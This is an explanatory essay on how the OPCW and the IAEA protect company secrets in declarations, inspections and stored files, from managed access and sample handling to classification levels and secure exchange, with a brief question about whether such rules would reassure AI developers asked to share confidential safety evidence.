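# How international organizations protect company secrets, and whether the same protections would reassure AI developers

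## What international organizations hold, and the two kinds of legal protection

Several international organizations keep files on private companies to check that governments obey treaties. Parts of these files would interest a competitor, a plaintiff's lawyer or a foreign intelligence service. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna have handled such material for decades under written secrecy rules. A newer question is whether similar rules would reassure AI developers if an international body asked them for confidential evidence.

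Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of inks and dyes and also a precursor of mustard gas. It is on the second of the three lists, or schedules, of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that the OPCW administers. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, a government must declare any site that makes more than one tonne a year of a chemical on this list, and a site that makes more than ten tonnes is open to routine inspection. A plant that makes 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is therefore subject to both. The declaration gives the owner's name, the plant's location down to the building number, its production capacity, last year's output and trade, next year's planned output with dates, and the kinds of product or buyer the chemical goes to. It doesn't include the recipe, but a rival could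 still learn a good deal from the capacity figure and the production dates. Inspectors get closer to the process itself. For up to 96 hours they may follow the feed lines to the reaction vessels, look at the control equipment, take samples and read records.

That information could later reach others in several ways. An inspector might disclose it, or another government might ask for the declaration. A company suing the plant's owner might demand the inspection report from the OPCW or from the government office that forwarded the paperwork. A journalist might file a freedom-of-information request with the same office. Different rules govern these routes, so a plant manager with a firm guarantee against one may have no protection against another.

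### What the OPCW and the IAEA collect, and how it reaches them

The OPCW verifies that the countries bound by the Convention, its states parties, neither make nor keep chemical weapons. Many ingredients of those weapons have ordinary uses, so it has to look at civilian industry as well as armies. It does not normally deal with companies directly. *Information About the Convention*, by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that each state party must set up a national authority to liaise with the OPCW. *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), by the OPCW's secretariat (its permanent staff), repeats that the state must submit the yearly declarations.

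The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes the British version of the route. Companies and universities enter their figures in a secure online database. The national authority, a unit of that department, deals with about 350 organizations a year and submits the declarations to The Hague through the OPCW's secure exchange system. In 2025 the OPCW carried out five inspections in the United Kingdom, only three of them at industrial sites. The OPCW therefore knows most British firms in the system through their declarations, and the firms' exposure depends mainly on what happens to those declarations.

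Other states parties can obtain some of a declaration's contents on request. For a site like the thiodiglycol plant, these are the owner's name, the address, the main activities and the identity of the chemical. The list does not include capacity or tonnage, although a broader clause elsewhere in the treaty has the secretariat routinely provide declarations to member states.

The IAEA uses measures called safeguards to verify that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that a country with a comprehensive agreement reports all its nuclear material, lists its nuclear facilities and supplies design information for each one, including those still under construction. The IAEA then checks that the account is correct and complete. The main commercial worry is about design information, because the layout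 of a fuel plant or an enrichment hall can reflect years of engineering.

Here too the data pass through a government. American nuclear firms report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which forwards what they submit. The NRC's *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lets a firm ask the NRC not to physically send a particularly sensitive document to the IAEA. The firm must identify the passage and give full reasons. The NRC weighs the firm's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and if it agrees to the request, it names a place where the IAEA can read the document. Similarly, the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* lets a state have the agency examine sensitive design information on the state's own premises. A document kept in its home country cannot leak from the IAEA's files in Vienna, but it remains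 subject to the home country's courts.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

A trade secret is information that has value because competitors do not know it and whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unlike a patent, it needs no registration and has no expiry date, but publication can destroy it permanently. Confidential business information is a wider category. For chemical declarations, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies a statutory list, set out in its *Confidential Business Information*. The list includes plant design, operating methods, chemical structures, research data, prices and any figure that identifies how much of a chemical a plant uses or makes, even if much of the industry could guess it.

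Companies fear lawsuits as well as spies because of discovery, the stage of a case in which the parties can compel each other to hand over relevant documents. Discovery is broadest in the United States. A party can also serve a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, on a supplier, bank or consultant that is not part of the dispute. A recipient who ignores it risks punishment for contempt of court.

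Secrecy alone is a poor ground for refusing to give documents to a court or an opposing party. American courts recognize no absolute privilege for trade secrets, and a confidentiality agreement between two companies does not bind a judge. The owner of the secret can usually get a protective order, which limits who may read the documents and what they may do with them. Often only the other side's outside lawyers and experts see the most sensitive pages. These orders work tolerably well in ordinary commercial litigation, but they depend on people obeying them, the judge can change them later, and evidence used at trial may become public.

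A company's own files are open to discovery whether or not it has dealt with an international organization. Sharing them gives the organization a second copy. It may also lead to documents that the company would not have chosen to write, such as an inspector's report on its plant.

### Confidentiality and immunity

Two kinds of law protect the copy in The Hague or Vienna, and people often confuse them. A confidentiality regime forbids the organization, its staff and its member states to pass the information to anyone who has no right to it. Immunity from legal process prevents national courts from hearing suits against the organization or ordering it to act. A related rule, the inviolability of archives, bars the authorities from searching or seizing the organization's documents or compelling it to produce them.

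The treaties cover confidentiality and immunities in separate provisions. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the duty to protect confidentiality in paragraph 5 and the immunities more than forty paragraphs later. The IAEA text covers the protection of "commercial and industrial secrets" in Article 5 and privileges and immunities in Article 10.

The main document on confidentiality is the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The secretariat may request only the minimum data it needs. Staff see confidential material only if their work requires it, must keep it secret even after they leave, and sign individual secrecy agreements that run for five years beyond their employment. States that receive information from the OPCW must protect it at the level the OPCW has assigned. These duties all fall on people inside the system, and none is addressed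 to domestic courts.

The OPCW's 1997 headquarters agreement with the Netherlands applies to the judge in Rotterdam. It gives the OPCW immunity from any form of legal process in the Netherlands within the scope of its official activities, except for certain claims over traffic accidents and over deaths or injuries that the OPCW or its officials cause there. It also makes the OPCW's archives inviolable "wherever located and by whomsoever held".

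Either protection can exist without the other. The American government's copy of a chemical declaration, for example, has confidentiality but no immunity. The U.S. Code section *Confidentiality of information* bars the government from releasing a company's confidential business information in answer to an ordinary freedom-of-information request, and an official who knowingly leaks it faces up to five years in prison. Yet the government must give the same information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if its chairman or ranking minority member asks in writing, and to other federal agencies that are enforcing any law. It must also provide the information when relevant in a proceeding under the chemical weapons statute "or any other law", preserving confidentiality only as far as it can without impairing the proceeding. The corresponding sentence in the BIS regulation covers only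 proceedings under the chemical weapons statute. It is debatable how far the Code's broader wording would help a private plaintiff, because it appears under a heading about enforcement actions.

Immunity can protect documents without making them confidential. In the OPCW headquarters agreement, the definition of archives includes all records, correspondence, computer data, photographs and recordings that belong to the OPCW or that it or its staff hold in an official function. Documents need not be secret to qualify, so a Dutch court cannot seize either a draft press release or the inspection report on the thiodiglycol plant. The immunity binds the Netherlands, not the secretariat, so it does not stop the OPCW from handing over a document voluntarily. If a staff member e-mailed the plant's report to a rival, the archives would remain inviolable. The plant's owner might then find the immunity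 an obstacle, because it also stands in the way of suing the OPCW, and under the OPCW annex the organization accepts no liability for breaches by its staff.

The headquarters agreement binds only one country. In the others, *Article VIII* gives the OPCW the immunities "necessary for the exercise of its functions" and leaves the details to separate agreements. The OPCW's agreement with the United Kingdom, for example, grants immunity from "every form of legal process", subject to exceptions. Rockwood states without qualification that the IAEA is not subject to the jurisdiction of national courts. *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización*, a legal study that first appeared in English in 2015, reports that the OPCW has protected its immunities with almost no legal conflict. That is encouraging for companies, but it also means that courts have rarely tested the OPCW's own wording.

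### Data that a treaty compels and data that a company volunteers

In the cases described so far, the company has had no choice. British law obliges firms that work with the relevant chemicals to provide the information and admit the inspectors, and the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse to submit a required report. In return, the company gets legal protections written specifically for information obtained by compulsion. These protections may not cover information that arrives some other way.

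Under American rules, a company that exports or imports a chemical from the first schedule, which covers nerve agents and similar chemicals, must notify the government in advance. BIS explains that the statute's provisions on confidential business information do not cover these notifications. Exporters must rely on export-control secrecy and the general exemptions to freedom-of-information law, while importers have only those exemptions. The statute's provisions do cover the same company's annual declaration about the same chemical. Protection therefore depends on the legal channel through which a company submits information, not just on how sensitive the information is.

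A company that volunteered a document directly to the OPCW would meet a similar difficulty. Under the OPCW annex, information is confidential if the state party that supplied it, and to which it refers, says so, or if the director general judges that a leak could damage the state it refers to or the working of the treaty. The company cannot designate the document as confidential itself, and damage to the company alone is not a ground for confidentiality. The annex also generally bans the release of information that the OPCW obtains in connection with the Convention, and this ban might well cover a volunteered document. The immunity covers the document as part of the OPCW's archives if the OPCW holds it in its official function, regardless of who sent it or why.

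Safeguards can be voluntary for a state but compulsory for its companies. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have no duty to accept IAEA safeguards, and Rockwood describes their agreements as voluntary offers. But once the United States has made its offer, regulations require an American fuel company to report to the NRC, and the most the company can do is ask that a sensitive page stay in the country. An organization that depends on true volunteers has to persuade them, because they can decline or stop halfway.

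Governments have begun to set up international assessments of what advanced AI systems can do and how they fail, including a United Nations scientific panel. Private developers hold much of the evidence: results of internal safety tests, records of incidents, details of training methods, and known security weaknesses. No treaty comparable to the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges states to collect this material and pass it on, so an international body usually has to ask for it. If a developer agrees, the material could leak to a competitor or a foreign government, or someone suing the developer could subpoena the international body. A confidentiality regime protects against leaks, but the developer would also need the body to have immunity to protect against subpoenas.

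## Inspecting a site without taking its secrets away

Confidentiality rules and immunities protect information that an organization already holds. The OPCW and the IAEA also try to collect less information. Their rules limit what inspectors may ask for and write down, and the OPCW's rules also cover the dust on an inspector's clothes.

### Routine inspections of chemical plants

The OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017) requires the organization to keep its requests for information to the minimum and to state them as precisely as possible. For the thiodiglycol plant, the state must provide whatever the treaty requires to show that the chemical went to permitted uses. It may also let inspectors see something unrelated, such as the recipe for an ink, if that would settle a doubt, but it can refuse. The policy says that what counts as relevant depends heavily on circumstances, so inspectors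 and their hosts have to settle many cases on the spot.

A visit starts with a briefing of no more than three hours. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention lists access restrictions and confidentiality rules among the briefing's topics. The inspectors can then question staff and examine records, within the limits of their mandate and any facility agreement.

A facility agreement is a standing arrangement between the OPCW and the state about a single site. For a plant like the thiodiglycol one, the treaty requires an agreement unless the state and the secretariat agree it is unnecessary. The OPCW annex on confidentiality requires the agreement to specify which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may see, how they take and analyse samples, which instruments they may use and where confidential papers are kept on site. The American model agreement in the Code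 of Federal Regulations has a separate attachment on photography and an optional annex for the state's own information controls. A plant manager can therefore argue about access to a locked room months before inspectors arrive.

The agreement is itself sensitive, because it describes the plant in detail and the secretariat keeps a copy. While negotiators were still drafting the treaty, Sweden proposed dropping these agreements, as Greco (1991) reported in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*. Sweden objected mainly to their cost, but also pointed out that without them the secretariat would not need to store such detail.

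The most sensitive papers, including process flow diagrams, site plans, photographs and lists of customers with the quantities each one buys, can stay at the plant. The plant may keep them locked up and bring them out only for the inspection. The secretariat doesn't classify papers it never receives, but inspectors must handle them on site with at least the care that the OPCW's highest category requires. This makes verification harder, because an analyst in The Hague who later has doubts about a diagram has no copy to check. Security also depends on the plant, since the policy applies the secretariat's minimum storage standards only "to the extent practicable".

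Inspectors will still notice things that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The policy forbids them to record such information in any form or to pass it on, even to the rest of the team. If they record it by accident, they must return the material to the state or destroy it under the state's supervision. An experienced chemical engineer may still remember the size of a reactor or an unusual arrangement of pipes, and the plant has to rely on the inspectors' secrecy agreements to protect those details.

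Equipment and clothing are easier to control. The policy counts chemicals in dust, filters and samples as information. Its precautions include cleaning instruments again, changing clothes before or after entering an area, and leaving personal belongings outside. Inspectors can also leave a detachable part of an instrument behind, or send the whole instrument to the secretariat under joint seal for decontamination while a representative of the state watches. The plant may keep an instrument only after the parties have explored every other option, partly because the treaty makes approved inspection equipment inviolable. A state therefore cannot simply confiscate a device that might hold a trade secret.

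Before the team leaves, the inspected state receives a list and copies of the material collected. Anything else the team gathered counts as irrelevant, and information that the state considers confidential may leave only if the state consents or has a copy. But the state cannot use this procedure to suppress evidence, because any fact that the team still considers relevant to compliance after full consultation goes into the preliminary findings. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the secretariat must put them into a less sensitive form if necessary before sending the report to anyone other than the inspected state.

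### Samples

A laboratory that tests a sample for a weapons precursor may also find the catalyst, the solvent or an impurity characteristic of one company's process. Because of this risk, the OPCW's policy sets conditions for sending samples to outside laboratories. The OPCW must designate the laboratory in advance, and the laboratory must sign a secrecy agreement specific to this work. After the analysis, the laboratory destroys the sample or returns it to the secretariat, and the state receives notice.

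These conditions did not satisfy the US Senate, which added its own when it approved the treaty in April 1997. Under Condition 18, the President certifies to Congress that no sample collected in the United States under the treaty will go "to any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". The certification makes no exception for suspicious or disputed results.

This is a strong protection for an American chemical company. But if an on-site test at its plant gave a disputed result, a foreign government would have to accept confirmation from a laboratory in the United States. Other countries could reasonably ask for the same arrangement, and then no state could have a suspicious sample from a rival's territory tested in a neutral country. The Senate was less protective of other countries' sites. Condition 13, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, requires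 the President to seek an urgent challenge inspection if there is persuasive information that another state party is violating the treaty in a way that threatens American security.

### Managed access in challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover sites that governments have declared. A state party that suspects another of a violation can also ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of a site there, whether or not the site has been declared. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, describes this right as a complement to routine inspections. A challenge inspection could take inspectors into a pharmaceutical laboratory or a military base that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, so the treaty provides for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets.

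*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the treaty's rules. The inspectors come from a specially designated list, and none may be a national of the accusing or the accused state. They negotiate access to each place with the inspected state, which may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. The state can restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's schedules and their breakdown products. It can also ask inspectors to choose a fixed number of buildings instead of visiting them all, and in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

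An inspected state that covers a machine must still make "every reasonable effort" to show that the machine has no connection with the suspected violation. It might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access to a place, it must make the same effort to clear up the suspicion by other means. It may invoke national security or constitutional limits on searches, but not to conceal a violation.

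Because this duty requires only "reasonable effort" and not proof, a state could comply with it and still leave the inspectors unconvinced. The treaty therefore requires the team to assess in its final report how much access and cooperation it received. If many of the machines at a site were covered, other governments can draw their own conclusions.

Earlier arms control treaties used some of the same techniques. As Greco explains, the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the inspected side to show that a covered object was not a banned missile, for instance by measuring or weighing it. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, escorts could refuse to open a container if any of its dimensions was under two metres, presumably because a tank would not fit inside. Chemical inspectors cannot rely on size, because a flask of nerve agent fits in a desk drawer.

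### Trial inspections before 1993

While the treaty was under negotiation, governments held national trial inspections at chemical plants and military sites on their own territory and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. The United Kingdom ran four at military facilities, where inspectors chose a sample of buildings to enter. According to Greco, the British government concluded that inspectors could examine even a nuclear weapons store effectively without learning its secrets. Other trials showed that inspectors could use modern instruments to check ammunition depots without exposing sensitive information. The United States used two trials to test a stepwise method, in which inspectors move to a more intrusive stage only if the results of the previous stage warrant it.

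The most useful finding for industry, which appeared in several trial reports, was that cooperation between inspectors, government representatives and plant staff was essential to solving confidentiality problems quickly. Greco also concluded that inspectors should select plants by a politically neutral method, such as random choice, so that a visit would not look like an accusation.

The trials are better evidence for routine inspections than for challenge inspections. In a national trial, a government inspects its own facilities and everyone involved wants the exercise to work, whereas a challenge inspection begins with an accusation by another government. No state party had requested a challenge inspection when *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory". The convention's detailed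 rules for managed access have therefore not been tested in a real dispute.

### Limits on nuclear inspectors

The IAEA's powers look much wider on paper, but its agreements with states narrow them considerably. According to Rockwood, the agency's founding Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" as necessary for safeguards. A state does not accept safeguards merely by joining the IAEA, however. It has to consent, usually in a safeguards agreement. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, inspectors on routine inspections go to agreed strategic points where they can measure or observe the flow of nuclear material. They have no general right to move around the plant, and the state can send escorts with them.

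The review of a plant's design follows the same principle. Under IAEA rules from the 1960s, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the review's sole purpose is to establish that the plant will permit effective safeguards. The agency may require only the minimum information needed for this and should carry out the review as early as possible. The later standard agreement lets a state keep sensitive drawings on its own premises, but they must remain readily available so that inspectors can consult them again if the operator rebuilds part of the plant.

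States also have a say in who inspects them. The IAEA needs a state's consent to the inspectors it designates. Under the standard agreement, the state may object to an inspector at any time, even after accepting them, and the IAEA must then propose a replacement. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors. The OPCW sends states parties a list of proposed inspectors, and a state has 30 days to reject a name. A state cannot remove an accepted inspector from the team once it has received notice of an inspection.

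This right has a legitimate use for companies. An operator might not want a competitor's former employee in its control room, though it would have to persuade its government to object. The right is also easy to abuse. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, and the IAEA protested that this effectively removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors in Iran.

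The Additional Protocol, an optional supplement that the IAEA adopted in 1997, gives inspectors access to more places, including some without nuclear material. In return, states can request managed access, and the IAEA must then agree to arrangements that protect commercially sensitive information, prevent the spread of knowledge useful for weapons, or meet safety and security requirements. These arrangements may not stop the IAEA from providing credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The chemical treaty, by contrast, requires the state to make a reasonable effort to give inspectors an answer. The preamble of the British protocol (UK government, 2024) restates the duty to protect industrial secrets and limits the frequency and intensity of inspection work to the minimum consistent with its objective.

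### Centrifuges and the Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Uranium enrichment plants presented a harder problem. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and most power reactors need around 4 percent. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate this lighter isotope from the heavier one. A single machine achieves little, so operators connect many in groups called cascades. The same machines can make uranium for a bomb if the operator connects them differently or runs the product through again.

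Operators wanted to hide the dimensions and materials of the spinning rotor, its bearings, and how the pipes joined the centrifuges. Competitors or a government that wanted its own bomb could use this information, so an inspector who learned too much would be both a commercial and a proliferation risk.

Inspectors could check a good deal without going near the machines. They could weigh and sample the cylinders of uranium entering and leaving the plant, because the total amount of uranium-235 has to balance. If *F*, *P* and *W* are the quantities of feed, product and waste, and *x* is the share of uranium-235 in each, then

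*F* = *P* + *W* and *F x*<sub>F</sub> = *P x*<sub>P</sub> + *W x*<sub>W</sub>,

which gives

*F* / *P* = (*x*<sub>P</sub> − *x*<sub>W</sub>) / (*x*<sub>F</sub> − *x*<sub>W</sub>).

If the natural feed contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the product 4 percent and the waste 0.25 percent, each kilogram of product requires about 8.3 kilograms of feed (3.75 / 0.45) and leaves about 7.3 kilograms of waste. The declared figures stop balancing if someone removes declared uranium, but they still balance if the operator connects an undeclared cylinder of feed and takes away the undeclared product. Inspectors therefore had a strong reason to enter the cascade hall, both to detect undeclared production and to detect a cascade producing highly enriched uranium.

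Disputes over access to these halls delayed a common approach for more than a decade. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) started the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Menzel (1984) reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that after two and a half years the participants chose "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade areas.

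The operator of a moderate-sized plant can usually expect inspectors to enter the hall four to twelve times a year, but they could arrive on any day, and the operator then has two hours to let them in. That is enough time to put certain items out of sight, but far too short to reconnect a cascade and remove the traces of unauthorized production. The inspectors look for changes in the piping or equipment and can take measurements, but they see the hall too seldom to study the technology at leisure.

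A lower limit on visits weakens the deterrent. Suppose an operator misuses a cascade for 30 days, visits fall on random days, and any visit in that period would expose the misuse. With twelve visits a year, the chance of detection is 1 − (335/365)<sup>12</sup>, or about 64 percent. With four, it is about 29 percent. Real inspections also include the checks on cylinders, which these figures leave out.

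The agreement was difficult even among close partners. In *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, Walker (2017) uses released government documents to reconstruct the talks between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which enriched uranium together. By late 1981 the British and West German governments feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo. Walker nevertheless judges that the partnership and the access rules together were worth more than a separate Dutch arrangement. In the wider group, West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States on whether safeguards should cover undeclared material and activities at all. The participants did not settle that principle, but they still agreed on what inspectors could do in the hall.

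### Resende

Brazil did not take part in the Hexapartite project. In 2004 it was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. It had placed panels in front of the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors see the machines. The government said the panels protected an original design, developed by the Brazilian navy, that foreign competitors might copy. Critics abroad suspected that the design drew on more foreign technology than Brazil admitted, and feared that Iran would demand the same treatment.

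Later that year Brazil and the IAEA agreed on a partial view. Inspectors could examine the pipes, valves and connections around the cascades, but not see the centrifuges. This was probably acceptable for checking the uranium, because the pipes show more about where the gas goes than a centrifuge's casing does. It did much less to settle the argument about where the machines came from. The IAEA has not reported any diversion of nuclear material at Resende, but outsiders cannot tell from this whether the panels hid an innovation or something embarrassing.

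### What inspectors may miss

Restrictions on access can give a violator time to remove evidence. At an undeclared site, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site allows up to 108 hours from when a challenge team arrives in the country until it enters the site. Bringing the team to the perimeter can take 36 hours, and a dispute over the perimeter's location can take another 72. That is enough time to empty a reactor, though probably not always to remove every chemical trace. While they wait at the perimeter, the inspectors can take air and soil samples and record vehicles leaving, but they may not search departing staff or their private cars. At a declared plant the delay can be much shorter, about 27 hours, because the state has 24 hours to bring the team to the perimeter and three for the briefing.

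Limiting how many buildings inspectors may enter makes them less likely to find evidence. If one of 20 buildings contains evidence and inspectors may enter five, choosing at random gives them a 25 percent chance of finding it. With evidence in two buildings, the chance rises to about 45 percent. Inspectors with good intelligence can do better, and a challenge inspection normally starts from a specific suspicion. But the state can move the evidence once it knows which buildings they have chosen, unless they enter quickly.

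Restricted chemical analysis works only if the lists are complete. The treaty's schedules did not include the type of Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 until an amendment took effect in June 2020. Before then, a test that reported only scheduled chemicals could have missed the agent even if it was in the sample. A full analysis would have been more likely to find it, but also more likely to reveal a company's process.

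The most serious failures may have little to do with covers and panels. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) recounts that Iran hid the scope of its nuclear activities, including undeclared enrichment, from the IAEA for twenty years. Inspectors could not negotiate managed access to activities they did not know about. Secrecy rules can still make such concealment harder to expose if they keep useful information from other governments and the public. Greco warned in 1991, when the IAEA already faced calls to publish more of its inspectors' findings, that the agency's strict confidentiality risked hampering the openness that confidence in a treaty depends on.

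## How collected information is classified, stored and shared

The most sensitive papers at a chemical plant usually stay there. But suppose that inspectors at the thiodiglycol plant cannot reconcile its output with its sales, and the government lets them take two documents to The Hague. One gives the process parameters, including the reaction's temperatures and pressures. The other lists the customers and how much each one bought. Both would be valuable to a competitor. The OPCW's rules determine how staff mark the documents, who may open them and which other governments can have a copy.

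### Who sets the level

The plant's government has the right under the OPCW annex to designate information as confidential, and it can also choose the level of protection. During an inspection, its representatives can set an initial level that takes effect immediately. In guidance for national authorities, the OPCW (2008) called the state's authority over the level "ultimate".

If the state hands over the customer list without naming a classification level, the inspector who receives it must give it the highest protection until the state specifies otherwise. When an unmarked document, such as a declaration, arrives at headquarters, the director general assigns it a provisional level and promptly consults the state.

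Company secrets can also spread through documents the secretariat writes itself. For example, an analyst who compares the customer list with other countries' import figures produces a memorandum containing information taken directly from the list. The analyst must mark the memorandum at least as high as its most sensitive source, and higher if the combination reveals more than the sources did separately. The director general or a delegate then sets the final level.

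The director general can designate a document as confidential even if the state has not. The policy's list of factors to weigh includes damage to a commercial firm and the advantage a competitor might gain, so a company's loss counts in practice, although the annex does not make it a separate ground. The director general must also consider the needs of verification and the benefits of informing the public about the treaty in general terms.

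### Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected

The OPCW policy has three classification levels. Each has a test based on the damage that unauthorized disclosure would do to the treaty's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, company, government body or private citizen.

| Level | Damage test | Examples in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Disclosure would be prejudicial | General reports on verification, routine confidential correspondence, internal working papers |
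| OPCW Protected | Disclosure may cause substantial damage | Unpublished information about production processes, general information about sales and costs, inspection reports and plans, facility agreements |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Disclosure would cause serious damage to the treaty, to national security or to commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, process flow diagrams, site photographs, process parameters, customer lists with quantities |

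The policy does not define "substantial" or "serious" by a sum of money, so its examples are the main guide to which level applies. They place both of the plant's documents under Highly Protected. A vaguer statement, such as that the plant sells mainly to ink makers, would probably fit under Protected as general information about commercial transactions. But the examples are only illustrations, and the state may choose another level for the information it supplies.

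Declarations appear among the examples for all three levels because the government that files a declaration chooses its level. Two countries could file nearly identical declarations about similar plants, one as Restricted and the other as Highly Protected. A government has little reason to choose the lower level, since its chemical industry might complain and the higher level adds only some inconvenience in handling.

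A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date. Senior staff, or another state that has received the document, can ask for the level to be changed if they have a clear operational need, but the secretariat cannot change the level of a state's information without that state's written consent. This applies even to a passage that the secretariat has quoted in its own report. The arrangement favours the plant's owner, but it leaves the OPCW with a growing store of old secrets, which the policy recommends reducing through periodic reviews.

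Some material in the archive does not meet even the test for Restricted. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, the OPCW's deputy director-general, Melono (2024), told the Commission, which settles disputes over confidentiality, that the secretariat had recently introduced a further marking, OPCW Official, for all unclassified material. The procedures for the other three levels did not change. The aim was uniformity, and one practical benefit is probably that an unmarked page now looks like a mistake, whereas before it could have been either unclassified or a confidential page that someone had forgotten to stamp.

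"Official" information is unclassified but still not public. The OPCW guidance describes strict control of unclassified information as standard practice, and the secretariat needs a state's consent to publish anything it received from that state. A company therefore still has some protection if its government does not classify a document, although fewer of the handling rules apply.

### Delivery and encryption

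Governments traditionally delivered confidential papers by hand. Under the 2008 guidance, an accredited representative made an appointment, went to a specified room at headquarters and handed over the document in front of two staff members, who checked the representative's identity card. A signed form recorded the delivery. When the secretariat had a confidential document for a government, it faxed the country's mission that "a document" was ready for collection, leaving out the title if that was confidential too. The guidance ruled out sending confidential papers by e-mail, post, courier or ordinary fax, because the secretariat could not guarantee that nobody had read them on the way.

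Since 2014, governments have also been able to use an encrypted channel, the Secure Information Exchange System. Each government may authorize up to four users, who each have a public key and a private key. The sender locks a file with the recipient's public key, and only the matching private key, which the recipient must never share, can unlock it. Before the first exchange, the government sends the secretariat a short code called a fingerprint, so that staff can check that a public key belongs to the named official.

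The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) reports that 67 of the 193 states parties had registered for the system by 30 April 2025, with 124 active users between them. By the same date, the secretariat had received 77 annual declarations on activities in 2024, 40 of them through the system. Using it remains optional, so nearly half of the declarations still arrived by other means.

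New terms in 2025 allow the secretariat to send registered governments files classified up to Highly Protected, including information from states that have not registered. A government that distrusts the system can still deliver its own declarations by hand, but it cannot stop the secretariat from sending the contents to other governments electronically.

The encryption covers attached files but not the message text, so users must keep classified details out of the message. The secretariat's responsibility for a file it sends ends when the recipient first downloads it successfully. After that, the file's safety depends on the receiving government's computers and staff. The terms also bar states and laboratories from making claims against the OPCW for losses arising from use of the system.

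### Access inside the secretariat

Inspectors bring the plant's two documents to headquarters. They may carry confidential material only for purposes connected with the treaty, and only as much as they need. At headquarters, the policy requires secure storage, special access controls for the most sensitive areas and a register of people in the building. Confidential computer files belong on a classified network, and repairs to its equipment must be supervised and recorded. In late 2021 intruders broke into a secure area of the headquarters, but the OPCW (2023) reported that states' confidential information remained protected.

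Staff must also replace plant names with codes and store files so that a reader cannot directly identify the plant, as far as effective verification permits. These measures would help if someone found a single page of temperatures and pressures. They would help less with the customer list, since someone who knows the ink trade might recognize the supplier from its buyers.

Staff may open documents only if they need to know the contents, whatever their rank. Each post's written job description specifies its access, and only certain senior managers may grant access to the people they supervise. For Highly Protected material, the authorization must be in writing and specific to the case. An analyst checking the plant's sales could therefore receive the customer list, but a colleague who books the inspectors' flights could not. The director general decides when it is unclear whether someone needs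 access.

The secretariat must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential material about activities there. Neither the annex nor the policy lets the state veto office staff. For inspectors, notice of their proposed appointment also serves as notice of access, and the state can reject an inspector at that stage. The state therefore has more control over inspectors, who visit a plant for four days, than over headquarters staff, who may work with its files for years.

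The policy calls for a log of every person who has seen a confidential item, with the date and time, and for regular audits of access to computer files. The secretariat must also be able to tell at any moment who has each Highly Protected document. An employee who wants to copy the parameter sheet needs the recorded consent of a different senior staff member, unless a standing order covers the copying. Each copy gets a number, and unused copies go back to a filing clerk. The Office of Internal Oversight audits these arrangements separately from the units that run them.

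Such records should deter casual browsing and narrow the list of suspects after a leak. They are less useful against an authorized reader who memorizes three temperatures or photographs a screen.

The personal secrecy agreement binds an analyst only until five years after employment ends. The annex's ban on disclosure has no end date, so a former analyst still may not sell the process parameters in the sixth year, but the secretariat can presumably no longer rely on the agreement, the simplest document to use against a former employee. Five years is short for a chemical process, because a plant may run the same reaction for decades. The secretariat has more leverage during employment, because supervisors must consider each person's record on confidentiality when they assess performance.

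Some people outside the secretariat may need access, such as the staff of a designated laboratory or an expert appointed by the OPCW. The director general or a single senior delegate must authorize each case, limit the information to the minimum needed and bind each recipient to a secrecy agreement. The secretariat must tell the state concerned, but the rule does not require the state's consent.

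### What other governments receive

A document's classification level controls how people handle and protect it. Who may have it, including which governments, is a separate decision based on the need to know, and for certain information that decision is already set out in the treaty.

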